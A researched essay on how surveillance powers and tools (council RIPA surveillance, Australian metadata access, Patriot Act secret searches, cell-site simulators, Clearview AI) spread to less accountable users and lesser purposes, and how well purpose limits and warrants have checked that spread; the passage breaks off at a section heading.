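# How AI and surveillance tools spread from accountable users to less accountable ones, and whether purpose limits can stop it

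## What does it mean for a capability to migrate downward?

In early 2008, an officer of Poole Borough Council in the south of England secretly watched a family for three weeks under a national surveillance statute to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council*, 2010). Between January 2025 and March 2026, the school police in Buford, Georgia, searched a licence-plate camera network more than 375 times to check where pupils lived, according to the network's search logs, which the digital-rights group EFF (2026) examined.

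Checking a school application is a much less serious purpose than fighting the crimes that police forces and suppliers cite when they argue for such tools. Surveillance powers and equipment have often spread this way, from a few closely watched bodies that handle serious matters to smaller bodies that face lighter checks and use them for minor ones. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, because software that recognises a face or follows a car works equally well for a murder squad and a school admissions office.

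A *capability* is something a tool lets its user do, such as identify a face or trace a car's movements. A *purpose limit* is a rule that confines a tool, or the data it collects, to stated purposes; the best-known example is in European data protection law. *Downward migration* is the spread of a capability to users under weaker oversight, to less serious purposes, or both. "Downward" has little to do with the user's size. A village constable who needs a judge's warrant is more accountable than a national agency that grants its own permissions.

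A capability can also grow while its legal name stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi gives the example of telephone metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and where) in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In the 1960s such records showed which numbers someone had called from a landline. Today they can show where a phone has been from minute to minute. Swedish legislators nonetheless kept repeating, almost word for word, the old assessment that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls. So an approval given decades ago may cover far more than the people who gave it intended, even with no new user or purpose.

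The two directions of migration are separate, and either can occur alone.

| | Purpose as serious as before | Less serious purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User as accountable as before | No downward migration: a second police force, under the same rules, traces stolen cars | A police force that bought plate readers for theft and violent crime looks up a noisy car |
| Less accountable user | A homeowners' association buys plate readers to look for stolen cars | A town council covertly watches a family over a school place |

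Buford is harder to place than Poole. The purpose is clearly a lesser one, but whether a school police force is less accountable than a town's ordinary police depends on who supervises each, which a count of searches does not show. Meijer and Thaens sort the harms of innovation by public bodies along two similar dimensions, low public value and low public control.

### What makes a user accountable

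Accountability here has five parts. A law grants the user the power and sets its limits. Someone outside the investigation must approve the tool's use in each case beforehand (*prior approval*). The user records what it did and why. An inspector with some independence reads those records. The person the tool is used on can complain to a body that can provide a remedy.

On 14 December 2022 the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and the European Union adopted a similar list in a declaration on when states may obtain personal data that companies hold. Its seven principles are legal basis, legitimate aims, approvals, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress. Under the declaration, officials should document their approvals, as Government News reported, and let only authorised people handle the data. The declaration is not legally binding, according to Eurojust's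 *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023). It also covers only governments, so it does not apply to a shopping centre or a homeowners' association with its own cameras.

The parts depend on one another, since a remedy is worth little to someone who never learns that a search took place. The Poole family won their case because the council had told them about the surveillance and because the Investigatory Powers Tribunal could find the flaws in a written authorisation. Prior approval had not helped them, because it came from the council's own head of legal services.

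Cases as different as a phone-records law and a face-recognition van can be compared on three measures: who may use the tool, for which purposes, and with what check before and after each use. Naarttijärvi describes a 2012 Swedish law that gave law enforcement agencies access to historical metadata to prevent, deter or detect crimes that could carry two years or more in prison. The agencies authorised their own access, which the government defended partly on grounds of speed. In 2019 Sweden moved the decision to prosecutors, after the EU's highest court had required approval by a court or an independent authority. This strengthened the check before use without changing the users or purposes, so the movement is not always downward.

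The check on a user can also weaken without the capability changing hands. Naarttijärvi calls this a "safeguard rollback" and thinks it gets too little attention because the changes are technical and dull. A 2007 Swedish act allowed preventive surveillance of a person only if there were "particular reasons to assume" that this individual would commit certain grave crimes. An evaluation found that investigators struggled to meet this standard. In 2015 the legislature replaced it with a "significant risk" standard, and set an even lower threshold for people who belonged to or supported an organisation that posed such a risk. The same agency, with the same aim, became a less accountable user.

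### Function creep and legitimate new use

Most writing on the subject uses the older term *function creep*, which means the gradual, contestable expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, regardless of who uses it. Function creep only partly overlaps with downward migration. A police force that begins to look up noisy cars is an example of both, but a homeowners' association that buys cameras to find stolen cars is an example only of migration, because the purpose has not changed.

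The legal scholar Koops observed in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data ...". A system's "proper" activity is what it is supposed to do, so the definition needs some agreed purpose to measure against. "Transformative" means that the new use differs in kind from the old one. "Imperceptibly" means that the people involved see only a little more of what they were already doing, which is why nobody objects at the time.

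For example, an officer might run a plate search for a stolen car, then for a car whose driver fled a crash, then for a parent's car. The keystrokes are the same each time, but the last search is meant to find out where a family sleeps, and its subject may be suspected of nothing more than filling in a form wrongly. Koops describes this as a change that looks linear but is actually non-linear.

Koops argues that function creep differs from innovation because the change goes unacknowledged. People object both to the new function and to the fact that nobody has treated it as something new that needs discussion. It seems to follow that an expansion is not creep if a parliament debates it under an honest description, even if it is a bad idea.

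The word "creep" is pejorative and, as Koops notes, has overtones of slowness, invisibility and stealth. Drawing on argumentation theory, he explains that people who use it are asserting that a supposedly small step is a change in kind, and are calling for a debate about that change. The word alone does not settle the debate, because a defender may reply that the system's use always lay within its purpose, or that the use is new and also good. Koops advises operators to review regularly what a system is doing and, where its function has shifted, either to justify the shift or to make it more acceptable.

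People also use the word "creep" for things that have not happened. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of literature on the COVID-19 pandemic, counted 30 works that raised the danger of creep and judged the discussion largely speculative. Much of it was based on earlier emergencies, such as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those precedents are a reason for worry but weak evidence about any particular new system.

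Arif Kornweitz rejects this framing in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. He argues that algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", so it is misleading to treat each new use as a departure from normal operation. He also argues that dominant interests usually decide what counts as a system's proper purpose. Some repurposing is plainly useful. Kornweitz cites researchers who used an algorithm for scoring patients' health risks in a way its designers had not planned, and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

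This gives some support to people who defend new uses, although Kornweitz is a critic of surveillance. Innovation often means finding a new use for a tool, and voters might well approve of that use. The school cases have two sides, because a family that lies about its address may take a place from a child who lives nearby. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard evidence that many people saw false applications as a growing problem. It confined its ruling to the facts before it and noted that legislators might one day create a specific offence. Buford's school district told a local news company that residency fraud was a continuing difficulty in a "highly sought-after district". Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, who ran 35 searches about pupils in three months, told EFF that they were investigating suspected false statements, which may be a felony there. On that account, the searches were ordinary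 criminal investigation and served no new purpose.

Nobody can safely assume that the public would consent to these uses of surveillance, or that it would refuse. EFF, which campaigns against the technology, doubts that the aldermen of Ridgeland, Mississippi, would have let their police search more than 20,000 cameras over a complaint about "music". That is a guess, though probably a good one. The evidence from Poole is firmer, because the council's cabinet later adopted a recommendation to stop using surveillance in school admissions. Wider public opinion is harder to judge. The scholar Ferguson, quoted by ASIS International, calls the backlash against plate readers the first sustained rejection of a police surveillance system in recent years, but adds that drones and real-time crime centres are spreading at the same time.

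Reviewing every small change in use would be unworkable, so there must be a way to pick out the changes that matter. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on the reuse of medical data, proposes fresh review only when a use undergoes "qualitative transformation", and lists use by law enforcement among the triggers. Continuing the same analysis on the same terms would not need new review. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* sets out a test for courts to apply when officials turn city data to policing or security. Judges would compare the original legal basis with the new use, look for explicit authority, and examine oversight, limits on access and retention, and the effect on people's rights.

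Both proposals emphasize authority and procedure, which seems right. The difference between creep and a legitimate new use is whether someone with the power to refuse had a real chance to do so, knowing what the tool would do and to whom. An approved use can still be harmful. It can also still be downward migration, because the term describes where a capability has gone, not whether it should have gone there.

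### Three routes

Capabilities reach new users and purposes in three main ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence behind.

Sometimes legislators widen the law. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. A committee that considered extending the scheme in 1988 called further exceptions "out of the question". After the attacks of 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, an act of 2007 gave the Security Service much broader preventive powers, and the government cited the old law as proof that the new one was not unusual. Naarttijärvi found that each reform in the Swedish record served as the precedent for the next. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts a similar expansion in the United States, where health authorities built prescription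 databases for prescribers and state laws then opened the same data to the police.

This route is at least public, since bills are published and voted on. But it defeats any safeguard that depends on the law staying the same. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with a national system in China for tracing AI agents to the people behind them, concedes that an authority permitted to trace serious criminals may in time trace people who commit minor infractions and the parties to civil disputes. Requiring legal process helps only while the list of acceptable legal grounds remains short. The paper treats this as a governance problem that no technical protocol can solve.

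Practice can also change without any change in the law. Ridgeland's former police chief told the press that plate readers helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". His department's officers later ran searches about noise and job applicants, and EFF blames the lack of any warrant requirement for such practices across the country. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes creep as expansion without an explicit decision, which makes it hard to detect because there is no bill to oppose or meeting to attend. The paper also identifies a subtler change, in which a system keeps its official role but its emphasis gradually shifts toward one side of that role. A purpose limit would not catch this, because the stated purpose stays the same.

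The last route is sale or copying. The Record counted about 4,500 police agencies and 1,000 businesses using cameras from Flock Safety, the company behind the cameras in Buford and Ridgeland. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also lists homeowners' associations and private citizens among Flock's customers, and notes that these buyers own the data their cameras collect. Police who search Flock's data have to log a purpose. A private buyer may have no statute granting it the power and no inspector or tribunal overseeing it, and it can buy the capability without any legislator or police chief deciding that it should have it.

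## What happened when surveillance laws reached town councils?

Poole Borough Council relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA). The Human Rights Act took effect the same year and let people challenge public bodies in British courts over intrusions into their private lives, so officials needed a clear legal basis for covert work. RIPA covered phone-tapping, phone records, informants, encrypted data and covert surveillance, and set different checks for different powers.

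Covert surveillance falls into two categories. *Intrusive surveillance* takes place inside a home or private vehicle, and councils may not use it. *Directed surveillance* means covertly following or observing particular people elsewhere, in a way likely to reveal private information about them. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009) describes very different checks on the two. A commissioner who had held high judicial office saw every intrusive authorisation when it was made. For directed surveillance, a manager in the same organisation signed the form, and inspectors later read a sample of the forms.

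Councils could authorise directed surveillance from the start, but they gained access to phone records later. In 2002 the Home Office proposed an order giving this access to councils and many other public bodies, then withdrew it after critics called it a "snooper's charter". A revised version took effect in January 2004. It let councils find out who held a number and which numbers that person had called, but not where the phone had been.

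A companion order stopped councils in England and Wales from using directed surveillance on grounds such as national security, public safety, public health and tax. It left only the prevention or detection of crime and the prevention of disorder. Five years later, inspectors were still finding council managers who granted authorisations on the abolished grounds, and the chief commissioner thought this confusion was central to the public row about councils and RIPA.

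Councils could already follow people before RIPA, since doing so takes only a car and time. The chief commissioner thought covert surveillance without an authorisation was "not unlawful but it may be unwise", because an authorisation protected the council if someone later challenged what it had done. So some of what looked like new council surveillance may have been councils starting to record what they already did. It is hard to say how much, because nobody counted council surveillance before 2000.

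### The Poole ruling

Poole had grounds for suspicion. The school was oversubscribed, and two callers had complained that the family did not live at the address on the application. One said Jenny Paton, the mother, had boasted of the deception, and that the family left lights on to make the house look occupied. The family owned two properties, and the schools two of the children attended had different home addresses on file.

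An education officer drove past both properties daily, sometimes watched from a parked car, and once followed Paton and her children along ten roads to a school. The officer concluded that the family lived outside the catchment area. But after weighing all the evidence, the council decided that they had lived inside it on the relevant date and offered the child a place.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers, ruled in July 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. The council's paperwork was poor. Admission depended on where the child "ordinarily" lived on 11 January 2008, but the form referred to a "permanent" home, and the surveillance began a month after that date. The applicant stated as fact that the parents had given a fraudulent address, although the officer was supposed to find out whether they had. The box for legal grounds named no specific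 offence. It listed national security as well as crime, although the 2003 order had stopped councils from using national security as a ground. This may have been leftover wording, since the form was a standard Home Office one.

At the hearing the council argued that it had been looking for an offence under the Fraud Act 2006. The manager who signed the form had already asked a colleague specialising in education law, and both thought a prosecution possible, if unusual. The family's lawyers replied that the only penalty stated on the school application form was loss of the place, and that the council had no record of prosecuting anyone over a false address. The tribunal found that the council's actual purpose was to check where the family lived and, if need be, stop the child taking up the place, and that the council had not shown it was preventing or detecting crime.

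The surveillance also failed the tests of necessity and proportionality, largely because of the three children, who were aged between 3 and 10. The council had named each child as a target without considering them separately, although nobody suspected them of anything. The tribunal declared the surveillance unlawful and published its findings. The family asked for no money, and Poole apologised, as Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported.

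Poole's manager asked whether there was a crime to detect and accepted a weak answer. An outsider with no stake in the school's admissions might well have pressed harder.

### Dog fouling, and the case for the councils

Some councils used surveillance in matters less serious than a dispute over a school place. BBC News reported in April 2008 that Derby, Bolton, Gateshead and Hartlepool had used it to investigate dog fouling, for which the penalty is a fine. A year later the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, said she did not want the powers used against people whose dogs fouled the pavement or who put their bins out on the wrong day.

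The chief commissioner disliked ministers urging councils not to use a power for things "plainly within the legislation". The Office of Surveillance Commissioners said this would only confuse councils, and that Parliament should debate and remove the power if the government wanted it gone.

The commissioner also defended the councils. They must enforce the law on minor offences that matter a good deal to residents, and they need evidence to do so. If they watch people covertly, the public is better off with a written record that someone can inspect. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2011) called reports about councils "misleading and often inaccurate" and found no systemic attempt to misuse the law. In 2010–11 more than half of councils granted five or fewer authorisations for directed surveillance, and about 16 per cent granted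 none.

These figures are good evidence that the typical council was not constantly spying on its residents. They are much weaker evidence about purpose, since a council could grant five authorisations and use them all to watch dog owners. The commissioner published offence categories for the more serious powers but not for directed surveillance, and chose not to give totals for each authority, arguing that numbers mislead without the facts of each case. The official reports therefore do not show how much of the surveillance was trivial.

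The 2009 report attributed most errors to inexperience, which came from using the powers so seldom. An education department that fills in these forms once in several years probably doesn't learn what a good one looks like, whereas a detective squad that does it every week does. This is a reason to worry about giving a power to hundreds of bodies that will each use it rarely, even if all of them mean well.

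### The reform of 2012

The coalition government that took office in 2010 changed the law. From November 2012, under the Protection of Freedoms Act, a council in England or Wales needed a magistrate's approval to use directed surveillance, run an informant or obtain phone records. A separate order restricted directed surveillance to offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison. It made an exception for the sale of alcohol and tobacco to children, which carries no prison sentence but which councils often investigate through test purchases. The six-month threshold did not apply to informants or phone records.

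Councils could therefore still use surveillance, but for a narrower purpose and with a stronger check in advance. They clearly could no longer use it against dog fouling. School places were less clear, because the threshold depends on the maximum sentence for the offence, not on how serious the particular case is. Fraud carries up to ten years, so a council that suspected a parent of fraud over a school application would easily pass the threshold. It would be up to the magistrate to recognise that the case was really about catchment areas.

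The reform also left a gap in the RIPA statistics, which do not include covert surveillance by councils over offences below the threshold. Such surveillance is not automatically illegal, but RIPA does not protect a council that carries it out, and human rights law still applies. Before the reform, the commissioner had argued that it was better for a body to authorise its surveillance than to risk going ahead without authorisation.

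### Did councils stop?

Official figures for the years before the reform combine councils with government departments and other bodies outside law enforcement. Departments granted more than half of the total, so the councils' share was less than half. From 2017 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which took over the inspections, counted councils separately.

| Period | Directed surveillance by councils | Directed surveillance by law enforcement |
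|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | fewer than 4,950 | 16,118 |
| 2010–11 | fewer than 4,240 | 13,780 |
| 2017 (nine months, scaled up to a year) | 310 | 5,989 |

The ceilings are probably close to the real numbers. In *The Grim RIPA* (2010), the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils over two years, an average of more than eleven per council each year. Since most councils authorised five or fewer in 2010–11, a minority must have carried out much of the total.

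Councils' use of directed surveillance stayed low after 2017. They authorised it 309 times in 2018 and 327 times in 2019, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, and 206 times in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). If Big Brother Watch's count is about right, councils now use it about a twentieth as often as they did before the reform.

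The surveillance commissioner cautioned that requiring a magistrate's approval may not have caused the fall. Authorisations by bodies outside law enforcement had already fallen by more than 1,400 in 2010–11, before Parliament passed the reform. Law enforcement agencies, which never needed a magistrate for directed surveillance, also cut their use by 57 per cent between 2010–11 and 2017, which IPCO described as part of a long decline from about 20,000 a year. Councils had also faced years of bad publicity and, after 2010, shrinking budgets. Between 2014 and 2016, the government moved their investigations of housing-benefit fraud, a common reason for surveillance, to a national department.

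Even so, the councils' fall of roughly 93 per cent up to 2017 was much steeper than law enforcement's. The reform probably explains some of the difference, but the figures do not show how much was due to the reform rather than to the loss of benefit-fraud work or to surveillance that councils stopped recording.

By contrast, council requests for *communications data*, the modern legal term for metadata (such as phone records) and account-holder details, rose from 212 in 2020 to 418 in 2024. Requests from all public authorities rose by only 31.5 per cent over the same period. The 2020 baseline somewhat exaggerates the growth, since councils may have investigated less than usual in the first year of the pandemic. Councils used covert powers 631 times in 2024. Two thirds of these uses were requests for communications data, and the rest were 206 authorisations for directed surveillance and 7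 for informants.

One possible explanation is that traders who cheat people now do so online, where inspectors need to identify an account holder more than they need to watch a shop. Another is that getting approval has become less of a burden. Following European court rulings on retained phone data, the government replaced magistrates in 2019 with a national office that handles only these requests. The office is independent of the councils, and its staff know the subject far better than a local magistrate who sees one request a year. Councils also no longer have to go to court. IPCO, which absorbed the office in 2024, reported that applications showed a consistently high understanding of the law.

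IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024. But its budget for 2025–26 was about 4 per cent lower than the year before, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

### Australia's list, and the way around it

A 2015 Australian law required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, but not the content, for two years. Because these records can reveal so much, the law also tried to control access by naming a smaller group of agencies that could obtain them without a warrant. The government reported that the number of agencies using the scheme had fallen from 63 to 20.

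The phone companies' trade body, Communications Alliance (2019), told a parliamentary committee that bodies cut from the list were still asking for records, but citing a different law. Section 280(1)(b) of an older statute, the Telecommunications Act 1997, permits disclosure where it is "required or authorised by or under law". Many public bodies have a general power in their own legislation to demand documents. Together, these provisions allow a council removed from the list to keep demanding records from phone companies.

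Councils used this route to investigate traffic offences, illegal dumping, billposters and unlawful tree removal. The trade body's members listed about 60 organisations that had sought records by November 2018 and another 27 by July 2019. These included the city councils of Brisbane, Bankstown and Liverpool, the Victorian Institute of Teaching, a taxi regulator and the Veterinary Surgeons Board of Western Australia.

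Press reports counted "more than 80" agencies on the lists, and later "over 100". But the lists include the federal police and several state forces, which had lawful access anyway, and some organisations appear more than once under different names. The lists also record requests, not disclosures, and a company may have had nothing to hand over. The phone companies had a commercial motive to complain, because many of these bodies did not pay for the work and some asked for help understanding what they had received. Even so, a strict count would leave dozens of bodies that the 2015 law was supposed to exclude.

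These bodies also escaped the conditions attached to the official route. An agency on the list must consider privacy before it authorises a disclosure, keep records and report to the minister, who reports to Parliament. To get data that a phone will generate in future, it must be investigating an offence that carries at least three years in prison. A council's requests under section 280 did not appear in the annual report that the government cited as proof that access had narrowed.

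Parliament's intelligence committee recommended in October 2020 that the government repeal section 280(1)(b). Its chair, Hastie (2020), in *Parliamentary Speech*, blamed the provision's "exceptionally broad language". The committee was also disappointed that the Department of Home Affairs had not helped it find a fix, according to iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access*. iTnews' *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole* reported that in February 2023 a new government agreed that the provision allowed access "without appropriate oversight and safeguards" and promised to replace it with one that named the bodies entitled to use it. InnovationAus noted that the government had accepted the recommendation "in principle".

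The section 280 route was still open at the end of 2025. ACMA, the Australian telecoms regulator, counted 5,113 disclosures under the section in 2023–24 (*Telcos and law enforcement report*, 2024) and 5,964 the following year, a rise of 16.6 per cent (*Telcos and law enforcement*, 2025). A surveillance bill that the government introduced in August 2025 has since become law, but none of the five schedules described in the Parliamentary Library's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) changes section 280. The Department of Home Affairs is working on a much larger rewrite of surveillance law, which INSLM, the country's independent monitor of security legislation, calls "long over-due".

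Section 280 accounted for less than 1 per cent of the 697,529 disclosures that the regulator counted in 2024–25. The section 280 figure covers every kind of recipient, so the councils' share is smaller still, and nobody publishes it. Almost all the other disclosures went to police forces and other listed agencies. But companies made 33 times as many disclosures under section 280 as through the official scheme's own channel for cases about fines and public revenue, where much of a council's work would naturally fall. They made only 180 disclosures through that channel that year. The regulator does not report who received the section 280 records or why.

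The official list can grow too, but publicly. The home affairs minister may add an agency for 40 sitting days of Parliament. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) names the two that the minister added in 2024–25, an anti-corruption commission in Canberra and the prison service of New South Wales. If the government had closed section 280 in 2015, a council that wanted phone records would have had to persuade a minister to add it to that list.

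### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

In the United States, a search power that legislators passed in response to terrorism stayed with federal investigators, but they came to use it routinely in drug cases. Officers who search a house under a federal warrant normally have to leave a copy of the warrant behind. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, lets a judge postpone that notice. Agents can enter while the occupants are out, take photographs and leave, and the occupants learn of the search weeks or months later. The judge must have reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could have a harmful result, such as danger to someone's life, destruction of evidence or serious damage to the investigation.

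The Justice Department told Congress that it had used the power 47 times by April 2003. That July, the House of Representatives voted 309 to 118 to cut off money for such searches, but the measure never became law. In 2006, Congress instead set a normal limit of 30 days on the delay, allowed judges to extend it, and required the federal courts' administrative office to publish yearly figures.

In the year to September 2010, the courts' office counted 3,970 requests for delayed notice, of which 3,034 (76 per cent) concerned drugs and 37 (0.9 per cent) concerned terrorism. Three years later it counted 11,129 requests, of which 9,401 (84 per cent) concerned drugs and 51 (0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism. These totals include requests to extend an earlier delay, so the number of searches was lower.

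Critics often cite these figures as a plain case of function creep. I would be too quick to accept that label if the text of the law did not matter, but it does:

 section 213 has never been confined to terrorism and applies to any federal crime. Judges had also allowed delayed notice before 2001, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld such a search in a cocaine case in 1990. Drug investigators were therefore doing openly, and far more often, something that courts already permitted.

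By the other measures, the power hardly changed. Federal investigators still used it, and a judge still had to approve each delay. But agents used it in cases further removed from the emergency in which Congress had passed the section. To reserve secret searches for terrorism cases, Congress would have had to write that limit into the section in 2001, and it did not.

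## How did military and federal tools reach small police departments?

A police department in the United States can usually acquire a new device without a new statute, although it cannot give itself a new legal power. Several ways of getting equipment also involve little or no debate by the local council that is supposed to supervise the police.

### Surplus, grants and gifts

The 1033 programme gives surplus military equipment to the police. Congress first allowed such transfers around 1990, for anti-drug work, and section 1033 of a 1996 defence act widened the purpose to law enforcement in general. A department requests items from lists of surplus equipment and pays only for shipping. Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) quotes a local official who called the programme "Uncle Sam's Goodwill Store", with stock ranging from assault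 rifles and armoured vehicles to computers and tube socks.

The programme has passed on equipment that originally cost more than $8.4 billion, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs it. The agency reports that tactical vehicles make up less than 1 per cent of transfers and small arms less than 2 per cent, but a count of transfers is a poor measure of the equipment's value or force. The military used to lend these items, monitor them and take them back. In the year to May 2026, the agency began handing over ownership of small arms and some vehicles, which presumably makes them harder to recall.

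Federal grants involve far more money. Congress greatly expanded them after the September 2001 attacks. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, the law professor Crump (2016) added up the largest grants.

| Grant programme | Stated purpose | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Program | Terrorism and other threats | $9.9 billion, 2003–2014 |
| Urban Areas Security Initiative | Terrorism in large, high-threat cities | $8.4 billion, 2003–2014 |
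| Justice Assistance Grants | State and local criminal justice | $3.8 billion, 2003–2014 |
| Port Security Grant Program | Security of ports | $2.9 billion, from 2002 |
| Operation Stonegarden | Border security | $361 million, 2008–2014 |

These sums also paid for training, weapons and much else, and few programmes record how much was spent on surveillance. Justice Assistance Grants are a partial exception. In the 2012 programme year, 113 state and local governments used these grants to buy licence-plate readers and 284 to buy undercover surveillance equipment. None of the grant programmes that Crump examined in detail required elected local officials to take part in the decision. Funding continues, and *How Border Patrol Is Helping Local Cops Expand Surveillance in California* (Sabino, 2026) reports that immigration enforcement funds have helped local police in the state add plate readers.

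A police department that spends its own money normally has to publish what it wants to buy and invite bids. Joint purchasing contracts let it skip this step, because one public body runs the bidding and others buy on the same terms. This saves a small town months of work, but it also removes a chance for someone outside the police to ask what the equipment is for.

The federal 1122 programme lets local police buy equipment at the federal government's discount for counter-drug, homeland security and emergency work. The Center for International Policy (2025), which wants the programme abolished, sent records requests to 125 jurisdictions and got data from 19. Those records showed $126.87 million in purchases, including $8 million that the group classed as surveillance technology. Nobody knows the national total. A campaigner told The Intercept (2025) that the military publishes data on 1033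 transfers but not on 1122 purchases.

Police foundations, charities that raise private money for a police department, can bypass the city budget, which leaves the city council no obvious point at which to object. ProPublica reported in 2014 that the Los Angeles police had obtained software from the data-analysis company Palantir through their foundation, with $200,000 from the retailer Target. Lipton and Hamid (2026) argue in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* that gifts from donors, suppliers and federal agencies all bypass the budget in this way.

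### Phone trackers in Baltimore

A *cell-site simulator*, often called a StingRay after one model, is a suitcase-sized device that imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones, including bystanders' phones, connect to it and send it their identifying numbers. The operator then tracks the target's phone by the strength and direction of its signal. A Baltimore detective said the device's range was about a city block.

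Intelligence agencies and federal investigators used cell-site simulators first, mainly overseas. A former US Marine told Capital News Service, a student-staffed agency in Maryland, about operating them in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008. Some Maryland police had them by then. The news service found that police in seven counties around Washington and Baltimore had spent at least $2.8 million on the equipment, including some federal grant money.

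Harford County, north-east of Baltimore, bought its equipment in 2011 with more than $400,000 from the Urban Areas Security Initiative, a grant meant for fighting terrorism in large cities. Jesse Bane, the sheriff who approved the purchase, said the county wanted the equipment to "stop the flow of drugs into the county" and used it about once a month. The purpose had changed from terrorism to drugs by the time the equipment arrived, rather than shifting gradually as officers used it.

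Courts were slow to notice because the FBI required police departments to keep the devices secret. *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* (Gillum and Linderman, 2015) describes an agreement that Baltimore's police signed in 2011. The agreement barred police and prosecutors from revealing information about the technology in court. They had to warn the FBI in time for it to intervene if a prosecutor seemed likely to do so, and the FBI could ask them to seek dismissal of a case to prevent disclosure. An FBI spokesman said such agreements were meant to keep criminals from learning how to evade the device, not to stop all discussion. But a Baltimore detective testified that, under the agreement, police were to withhold evidence even if a court ordered them to produce it, and he admitted ignoring a subpoena.

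The same detective said in April 2015 that the department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. Later that year, *Police secretly track cellphones to solve routine crimes*, a USA Today investigation by Heath, showed that the department had used them to track a phone stolen from a parked car, a car thief and a woman who made harassing calls. According to VICE, the investigation identified 837 criminal cases, ranging from homicides to petty crime. The Washington Times (2015) put the number at nearly 2,000.

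In the smallest documented case, Annapolis police used their simulator to look for whoever had robbed a delivery worker of 15 chicken wings and three sandwiches, worth $56.77. They did not find the culprit. Robbing a delivery worker is more serious than the price of the food suggests, and "routine" crime is often serious to the victim. In one of the Baltimore cases, police were looking for a phone stolen at gunpoint from a 77-year-old woman.

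No statute or grant set a common purpose for the device, so each department chose its own, and practice varied a good deal between neighbouring forces. Montgomery County's police said they used it for violent felonies and not for minor or property crimes, and reported that 24 of 80 uses in a year were for homicides. Howard County used its system most often for drug cases, and made one arrest in 41 of them.

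### What changed after the secrecy broke

Maryland judges began to lose patience in 2014. When a detective cited the FBI agreement as a reason not to answer questions, Judge Barry Williams replied, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court." Prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In another case, Baltimore police had used a simulator to find Kerron Andrews, an attempted murder suspect, under a *pen register* order. Such orders let police obtain lists of the numbers a phone calls and gets calls from, and they require less evidence than a search warrant. In August 2015 a judge threw out what the police had found. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, knew of no earlier ruling that threw out evidence because police had used a simulator without a warrant. A Maryland appeals court upheld the decision in March 2016 and said that the secrecy agreement had obstructed the court's work.

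In autumn 2015, the Justice and Homeland Security departments told their own agents to get a search warrant before using a cell-site simulator, with some exceptions. They also set deadlines for deleting bystanders' data and required audits. These rules did not apply to local police acting alone, but California, Virginia and Washington State passed their own warrant laws. Maryland had required a court order based on probable cause for real-time phone tracking since October 2014. A 2016 bill that would have required police there to tell judges when they planned to use a simulator died in committee.

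The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. It expressly left real-time tracking undecided, so the rules for cell-site simulators still depend on lower courts, state laws and departmental policy. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the Secret Service and immigration investigators had not always obtained the court orders they needed to use simulators.

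Warrants greatly strengthened the check before use, but they did little to limit what the tools were used for. The Annapolis police had a court order in the chicken wings case. A judge asks whether there is good reason to think a search will produce evidence of a crime, but usually not whether the crime is serious enough to justify the tool. Britain's six-month threshold for council surveillance addressed the seriousness of the crime, but most American simulator rules do not.

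### Clearview AI, before anyone had bought it

Departments needed a purchase order to get phone trackers, but individual officers could start using Clearview AI's face search without their department signing anything. Clearview, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face. It offered free trials directly to officers.

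BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at 1,803 publicly funded bodies, mostly police departments, had used or tested Clearview AI's facial recognition tool before March 2020, running nearly 340,000 searches. In many cases, the heads of these bodies did not know about it. One company email encouraged a police lieutenant in Green Bay, Wisconsin, to try the tool on friends, family or a celebrity, and to "feel free to run wild".

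On the three measures, anyone who accepted the offer could use the tool, users chose their own purposes, and their employers did not check this use because they did not know about it. The numbers come from leaked company data and include people who tried the tool once, so they overstate regular use.

Officers had reasons to like Clearview's app. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the Indiana State Police had solved a shooting within 20 minutes of trying the app on a bystander's video of the gunman. A department can hardly judge such a tool without testing it, but it could run the test on old cases, with a named supervisor and an end date. The free accounts required none of these safeguards. In a 2022 lawsuit settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving trials to officers without their employers' approval.

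### Crump's argument

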